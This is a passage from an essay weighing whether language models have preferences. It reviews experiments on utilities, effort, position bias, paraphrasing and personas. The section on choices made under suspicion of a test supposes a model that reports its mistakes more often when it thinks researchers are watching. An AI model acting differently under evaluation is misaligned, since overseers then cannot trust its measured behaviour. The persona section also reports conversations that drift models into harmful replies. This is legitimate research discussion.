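Buchanan and Foster also point out that a language model gives every possible next word a numerical score, and the rule for turning these scores into probabilities is the same as a standard economic model of choice. For models whose workings are public, they could therefore read the scores for "A" and "B" directly and treat them as utilities. The mathematics is correct, but it applies to any word a model produces. A model completing "The capital of France is" also scores "Paris" above "London", and nobody would conclude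 that it prefers Paris. The evidence for a preference is that the scores change in an orderly way with risk and return.

### Good causes and mediocre essays

We expect people who want an outcome to work harder when it depends on their work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first estimated each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or animals of various species. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, describes most of these preferences as sensible, such as valuing elephants above cockroaches.

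Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the models that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a specified outcome. Other language models compared pairs of pieces without seeing what the sponsor would fund.

| Prompt A | Prompt B | Share of comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
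| An appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but offering them what they preferred made no reliable difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

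This is strong evidence against treating the utilities as general motives, but the models' beliefs could also explain the result. Effort depends on beliefs, as Tony's choice of restaurant does. A model that treats the sponsor as fictional, or doubts that a better essay would change the result, has no reason to try harder. The harmful outcomes make this explanation less likely, because they affected the work even though the sponsor was just as fictional. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to resist, so the models may have been reacting to the harmful wording.

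Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a similar divide. They measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then gave the same models separate requests. The rankings closely predicted which recipients the models would recommend to a user, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

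The rankings hardly predicted how well the models worked. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The largest gain was less than one percentage point. Longer tasks with software tools showed no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Slama and colleagues think the rankings probably reflect associations learned in training, but also suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress a preference that would otherwise affect their work.

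Some results point the other way. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, models persist longer for some recipients than for others. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that discouraging prompts reliably make models perform worse, while encouraging ones, such as the promise of $1,000, have mixed effects. But discouraging prompts could affect performance in the same way as an appeal to make an effort, without involving anything the model prefers.

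### A disposition, a role or a pattern

On Guala's account, these experiments show that models have dispositions to choose, though the dispositions may have few tracks. Tony's preference for Vesuvio affects where he books, how far he will walk and how much he will pay. The donation preferences affect what the models say about recipients in rankings, advice and refusals, but barely affect effort. It would be safer to ascribe to these models a preference about whom to recommend than a preference for the recipient's success. The risk preferences pass Guala's test more convincingly, since the models respond smoothly to changes in the extra return for taking a risk.

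The essays are a bigger problem for functionalists, because a ranking that leaves effort unchanged plays only part of the motivating role. But Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence for that part. In larger models, the utility of "a Democrat wins the presidency" was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances, as we would expect if a belief about those chances combined with a separate ranking of the candidates. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict utilities from the models' internal activity while they processed a single outcome. However, this shows only that the activity carries the information, and the models may not use it to choose. The monkey experiments had the same problem, which stimulating neurons partly solved.

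Ross would ask whether a ranking describes a model's choices more briefly than a list of them does. Ten questions, one from each of Wang and colleagues' categories, form 45 pairs, so listing the choices takes 45 binary digits. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten questions, so specifying one ranking takes 22 digits, and each exception takes six more. The ranking is therefore shorter than the list if it gets no more than three choices wrong. By the same test, "take whichever comes first" describes how Llama 3.3 70B chose between work assignments much better than a ranking does. Ross would also want the pattern to hold for new choices, as Zhou and Ackerman's utilities did, and to respond to relative costs, which Wang and colleagues did not vary.

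### Repeating what people write

A sceptic can accept all these patterns but argue that the models are only repeating what they learned from text. People often complain about sorting lists and seldom about inventing metaphors. A model trained to continue human writing might therefore pick the shorter list because that is what a person would say. A better model of human writing would do this more consistently, which could explain why aversion to tedium increases with capability.

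Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning the models' training objectives do not easily explain them. Companies want to sell models that do tedious work, so they have no reason to train models to avoid it. This is a good argument against deliberate training, but the preferences could still come from imitating human text. Separating these two explanations would require testing models before companies train them to be assistants, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge they could not do.

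The leisure questions are especially open to the sceptic's reading. When the twenty models wrote freely, 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The researchers built the leisure questions to elicit such essays. If a model tends to choose the question that leads to the text it would most readily produce, it will choose leisure questions, and we learn little more than we knew from the essays. When the models had software tools, they spent their free time quite differently. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

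Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that models merely repeat their training data, since haphazard biases would not produce a consistent ranking. But people's writing is not haphazard. Most writers agree that saving more lives is better, and a model that absorbed this view would rank outcomes consistently. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that overlapping training data explain why larger models' utilities resemble one another.

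Where a disposition came from doesn't determine whether it is a preference. Tony's dislike of pepperoni is a preference even though it came from a bad evening. Buchanan and Foster trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0045, and on new investments it chose as if β were 0.00456. We know this attitude to risk came from training, but we can still use it to predict what the model will choose.

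Imitation matters because it changes what we should predict. A model that has learned what people say about dull work should say the same when asked, but it won't necessarily do worse on a dull task when it has no option to refuse. The essay experiment and most of the donation results fit this prediction, but the differences in persistence are harder to reconcile with it.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a more direct test. The researchers told models that two currencies, Tanas and Tenits, exchange one for one, and that people had preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. That choice doesn't show which currency people like better, because anybody would rather have 28 coins than 26 of the same value. If a model then favoured Tanas when the amounts were equal, it would be copying the link between the name and the word "prefer" without learning anything about what people prefer.

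## One language model under different prompts and personas

A model that favours Tanas because the name appeared near the word "prefer" would favour Tenits if the experimenters had swapped the two names. Its choice lacks counterfactual stability, meaning that the pattern would not persist if irrelevant features of the situation changed. People's choices aren't perfectly stable either, so a sensible standard has to allow for degrees. It seems reasonable to ascribe a preference to a language model to the extent that:

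- its choices do not depend on the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the question;
- its choices respond in an orderly way to costs;
- when a prompt changes its choices, we can trace the change to new information or to a change in the decision unit (whatever is doing the choosing);
- preferences estimated from some choices predict its choices in new situations.

All three accounts have reason to accept this standard. Suppose a model always takes the first task on the list. Guala could ascribe to it only a disposition to take whatever comes first. A functionalist would have no evidence of a state that ranks the tasks, and Ross's shortest description of its choices would not mention the tasks.

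### The first option on the list

Suppose the tasks in our earlier Elo example are writing crossword clues and sorting words, with a preference of 100 points for writing clues and a bonus of 200 for whichever task comes first. Without the position bias, the model would choose the clues 64 per cent of the time. With it, the model chooses them 85 per cent of the time when they come first and only 36 per cent when they come second. A researcher who tried only the second order would conclude that the model prefers sorting words.

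Averaging the two percentages gives about 60 per cent, which understates the preference. Averaging the two gaps in points (100 + 200 and 100 − 200) gives the correct figure of 100. A bias as large as Llama 3.3 70B's 964 points makes the understatement much worse. The model would then choose the clues 99.8 per cent of the time in one order and 0.7 per cent in the other, for an average of 50.2 per cent. A researcher might need thousands of trials to detect the preference, and the preference would hardly affect the model's choices.

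A position bias is therefore compatible with a preference, but we can subtract the bias only if it works the same way for every pair. With the same bias of 200 points, if two tasks are 300 points apart, the model should choose the higher-scoring one 95 per cent of the time when the bias favours it and 64 per cent when it doesn't. If the observed figures were very different, a single score for each task would misdescribe the model. We can apply the same test to people. If Joe always takes whichever food is nearer the front of the counter, he has shown no preference between cake and fruit. If he takes the fruit 85 per cent of the time when it is in front of the cake and 36 per cent when it is behind, we can ascribe to him both a mild preference for fruit and a habit of taking what is nearest.

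In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested thirty models on 960 investment prompts. Each prompt offered either $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. If the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the choice should have been easy.

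The researchers concentrated on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when they swapped the options. With a deadline of one to five years, it chose the useless option about half the time. Its choices depended strongly on which option came first, so it was not undecided. The options' labels made almost no difference, and neither did the size of the later reward, which should not matter here because the reward arrives too late. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed when the deadline was longer.

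So a model can pass an order test on one version of a question and fail it on another. The estimates of patience that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report also vary with the setting. In the formula we used for the smoker, *k* is about 0.013 per day for people and below 0.005 for the language models, so a reward of $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a typical person and $71 to a model with a *k* of 0.004. But step-by-step reasoning made the small model less patient and a model about twice its size more patient. It would be safer to ascribe a degree of patience to a model *in a given setting* than to the model in general.

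### The same question in other words

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles models endorse with their choices in particular situations. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and several concrete scenarios for each question. Their simplest measure of deviation is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it chooses accordingly. If it endorses the principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reached the maximum of 1, a complete reversal.

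These figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency, because some scenarios don't test the same thing as the general question they were matched with. One general question was whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model had to imagine being Peter and choose between a very attractive woman and a better-paid one. Someone could consistently believe that most people put looks first and still choose the better-paid woman. Another scenario raised the number of people a swerving car would kill from one to two, which is a good reason to reconsider.

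It is more troubling if a model agrees that language models should avoid gender stereotypes but fills in "she" for a nurse and "he" for an engineer, because new information can't explain the difference. Gu and colleagues used the ten paraphrases to average out the effects of wording, but for judging stability, it would be more useful to know how much the answers differed between paraphrases.

Surveys of models' values have the same weakness. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that compare models with human cultures: that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They found significant limitations in such surveys. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*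 cites Rozen and colleagues, who similarly found that whether models seem to have coherent values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

The preferences people express also depend on how economists elicit them. Students, for example, valued a coffee mug differently depending on whether they already owned it. We can still say that they have preferences about mugs, since almost any student would take a mug over nothing, or $20 over a mug, but they don't have a precise price that holds in every setting. It would be equally sensible to attribute to a model only the preferences that survive rewording.

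### Weighing a missed illness against a false alarm

Testing how a model responds to penalties is easier if we know what it believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models simplified medical cases. For each case, the model estimated the probability that the patient was ill and, separately, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain each model's decisions.

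Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, and the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to the patient being ill. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring were 1 instead, the model should diagnose the illness.

The table gives the share of decisions that fitted each set of costs.

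| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs estimated from its choices | Costs estimated after the model saw its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities predicted their decisions poorly. The estimated costs predicted them better, but in some settings the models deferred almost every time. This made their decisions easy to predict but revealed little about how they weighed one kind of error against another.

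For the last column, Yamin and colleagues added each model's own earlier estimate to its prompt. The model could have worked out everything in the estimate from the case, yet the models became more decisive and acted as if deferral carried a larger penalty. This seems to violate the condition that we can trace a prompt's effect to new information.

But the students who misjudged two-stage risks behaved similarly. Fewer of them bought index insurance when they could see the combined odds, which they could have calculated themselves. We can say that these students had not fully used what they knew, and the same may be true of a model that decides without first estimating a probability. If so, its choices after seeing the estimate are better evidence of how it weighs the costs, but worse evidence of what it will do for a user who supplies no estimate.

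Yamin and colleagues also told the models what costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but many moved too little or too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. The researchers predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the stated costs exactly, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs implied by the model's new decisions, but this is closer to a description than a prediction because it relies on the decisions it is supposed to predict. When they gave the models accurate probabilities and assumed that the models' costs would stay the same, their predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26.

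People may not meet this condition any better than language models do. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than human participants, but the paper also cites irregularities in how models trade money against comfort.

### Choices made under suspicion of a test

A model could meet every condition in an experiment and still behave differently elsewhere, because its choices may depend on whether it suspects a test. Suppose it reports its own mistakes 95 per cent of the time when it thinks researchers are testing it, and 55 per cent of the time when it thinks it is doing ordinary work. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten trials, the researchers will record a rate of 91 per cent. If it suspects a test in only one out of ten ordinary conversations, the rate there will be 59 per cent. Researchers would not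 detect this difference by changing the order or wording of the options if the model remained just as suspicious.

On Guala's account, this model, like Tony, has a stable disposition that depends on a belief. The experiment explored only one track of that disposition. We could say that the model prefers to report mistakes and that something masks this preference in ordinary work, or that it prefers to look honest to researchers. The recorded rates fit both descriptions, but we would expect different behaviour under each if the model believed that an ordinary user would check its work. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about being watched while keeping the task the same.

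Human participants also know that they are in an experiment, and this can change what they choose, just as Tony might order a salad if his doctor were at the next table. When people are paid according to their choices, trying to impress the experimenter can cost them money. Making a model do the task it chooses may have a similar effect, but it doesn't remove the suspicion. The most useful evidence would therefore come from choices that models make in ordinary use.

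### What a persona changes

A prompt can also change the character, or persona, that a model enacts. After training, the default persona is a helpful assistant. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how preferences vary between personas and looked for the basis of those preferences inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

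They first had the default assistant choose between pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks, and estimated a utility for each task. They then looked for a formula that would recover these utilities from the model's internal activity:

û = w · x + b

Here x is a long list of numbers that describes the model's activity after it has read a task, w is a list of weights that the researchers call the preference vector, and b is a constant. The formula multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. Its estimates û correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 for tasks on topics the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

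A formula like this might only detect the kinds of task that an assistant usually likes. Gilg and colleagues tested this by applying the formula to Gemma under other personas, including a mathematician who loves proofs and hates vague tasks, and an evil character. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. If the formula measured only what the assistant likes, its estimates should also have correlated negatively with the evil character's utilities. Instead the correlation was weak but positive, at 0.24.

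Another test compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a reply that carried out the request. On average, the harmful ones scored 4.5 points lower under the assistant persona but 1.2 points higher under the evil persona. A similar formula fitted to a program that represents only the content of a text did not show this reversal. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

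The researchers then added the preference vector to Gemma's activity while it processed the words of one task and subtracted it for the other, much as others had stimulated monkeys' neurons. Depending on the strength and direction of the intervention, Gemma chose a given task between 1 and 99 per cent of the time. A random vector had no effect. The preference vector also changed choices under the other personas, and could even make the evil character choose a helpful task. This is evidence that the vector does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

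For functionalists, this is better evidence than the ability to read utilities from a model's activity, because it shows that the activity affects choices. But the same intervention did not work on Qwen, and several unrelated vectors predicted preferences about as well. In Gemma, the intervention worked best at the 23rd layer, while the predictions were best at the 32nd, so finding where a preference is easiest to read does not show where it most affects choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar gap for patience.

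The default persona is fairly insensitive to wording. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a helpful assistant, its utilities correlated at 0.975 with those it had without such a prompt. Long conversations can shift the persona more. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. In this activity, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, which was near one extreme. Coding requests kept the models close to the default assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away from it, sometimes until they gave harmful replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

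Ross's view that a new utility function makes a new agent would make it too easy to explain every inconsistency by saying that a different decision unit made the choice. Even if prompts and conversations can replace one persona with another, it seems reasonable to speak of a new persona only if many choices change together and we can identify the persona without relying on the choice we want to explain. The mathematician prompt meets this condition, since it should affect choices between hundreds of tasks. A measurement like that of Lu and colleagues could provide independent evidence that the persona has changed. Swapping the order of two tasks gives no reason to think that a different character is choosing. A prompt such as "you adore cheese" falls in between, but since it concerns a single subject, it is simpler to say that one preference has changed.

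People also choose differently in different roles. A member of the hiring committee may ignore a rumour about Smith at work but act on it in private, and we can explain the difference by the committee's rules. The member still has other interests while on the committee, such as getting home for dinner, and these may affect the vote. It is less clear that a language model has any preferences of its own apart from those of its personas. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences that all the personas tended towards, and found no clear sign of one.

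### Weights, personas and conversations

In the claim that "the model" prefers crossword clues, "the model" could mean several things. One is the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that every conversation uses. (These differ from the weights in the preference vector, which the researchers fitted afterwards.) But the same weights can support several sets of desires at once. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a language model has to represent what both of them want.

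A single ranking for the weights would therefore be of little use. If we averaged the assistant's ranking with the evil character's, the result might not predict the choices of either. Guala could still ascribe to the weights a disposition to choose proofs under one prompt and harmful tasks under another, but this would be more like a list of rankings than a preference. It seems better to treat the weights as part of the causal basis of the preferences, as we treat the car buyer's brain.

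Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a different candidate in their interpretationist guide to what ChatGPT wants. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs and desires to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology. Beliefs and desires likewise exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system represents them separately. Goldstein and Lederman call this "objective interpretationism". On this view, which is close to Ross's account, the preference vector is useful evidence but not necessary.

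Goldstein adds that each conversation is roughly its own agent. On this view, people often talk of role play because they mistakenly look for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. If a mathematician speaks in one conversation and an evil character in another, their different desires are not inconsistent, because they belong to two agents.

The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He describes the things we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and ties each quasi-agent to the memory of a conversation, which he calls a thread. The prefix leaves open whether quasi-agents have beliefs and desires in the full sense. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the corresponding desire. He thinks a core of consistency is enough for this, even if the system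 is erratic on some subjects.

A single conversation can run on several machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains Chalmers's view by comparing the interlocutor to an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart while computers around the world store and update it. Keeling and Street (2026) report in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees. He argues that no lasting mind corresponds to a character in a conversation, because several language models may help to produce that character. Keeling and Street reject this conclusion. Even if Birch is right about minds, his argument is a weak objection to attributing preferences in the economist's sense, since a household or a hiring committee can have such preferences although several people produce its choices.

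Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of conversations and leaves out experience. This is reasonable if we want to know whether it matters to anyone that a model gets the task it chose. But it does not affect whether we can predict the choice, and none of the three accounts requires a chooser to have experiences.

The experiments pose a problem for the view that each conversation is a separate agent. Wang and colleagues started a new conversation for every choice, so on this view their scores combine the choices of hundreds of agents. Even two consistent rats can appear inconsistent if they have different tastes and their choices are combined. The method is still defensible because the conversations all began with the same weights and nearly the same prompt. Such agents should have the same dispositions until their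 conversations diverge.

Dennett's test also gives us a reason to ascribe the same preferences to different conversations, because a shared ranking takes fewer binary digits to describe. A ranking of ten questions takes 22 digits, so separate rankings for 1,000 conversations with the default assistant would take 22,000. A shared ranking would take 22, plus some corrections for conversations that differ from it. This does not make the conversations one agent, since separate agents can have the same preferences.

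In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish three things that the mind could belong to. It could belong to the running conversation, whatever persona that contains, to a persona within one conversation, or to a persona across all of a model's conversations. We can also ask which of these has preferences. On the first option, when a conversation drifts away from the assistant persona, one agent has changed its preferences. This seems natural if the change is gradual, as it was with the extra price that Tony would pay for Vesuvio. If a user tells the model to become an evil character and it does so at once, the second option seems better.

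Conversations also contain different information, which is a practical reason to treat them separately. Suppose a user tells the assistant in one conversation that Vesuvio is closed tonight. The assistant recommends Bella Napoli in that conversation and still recommends Vesuvio in every other. The two recommendations need not reflect different rankings of the restaurants, but an economist who ignored the boundary between the conversations would think the assistant had contradicted itself. Within a conversation, earlier statements affect later ones. Gu and colleagues had to start a new session for each prompt because models tended to choose in line with principles they had already endorsed. Tony's friends have a similar effect on him when they remember that he said he preferred Vesuvio.
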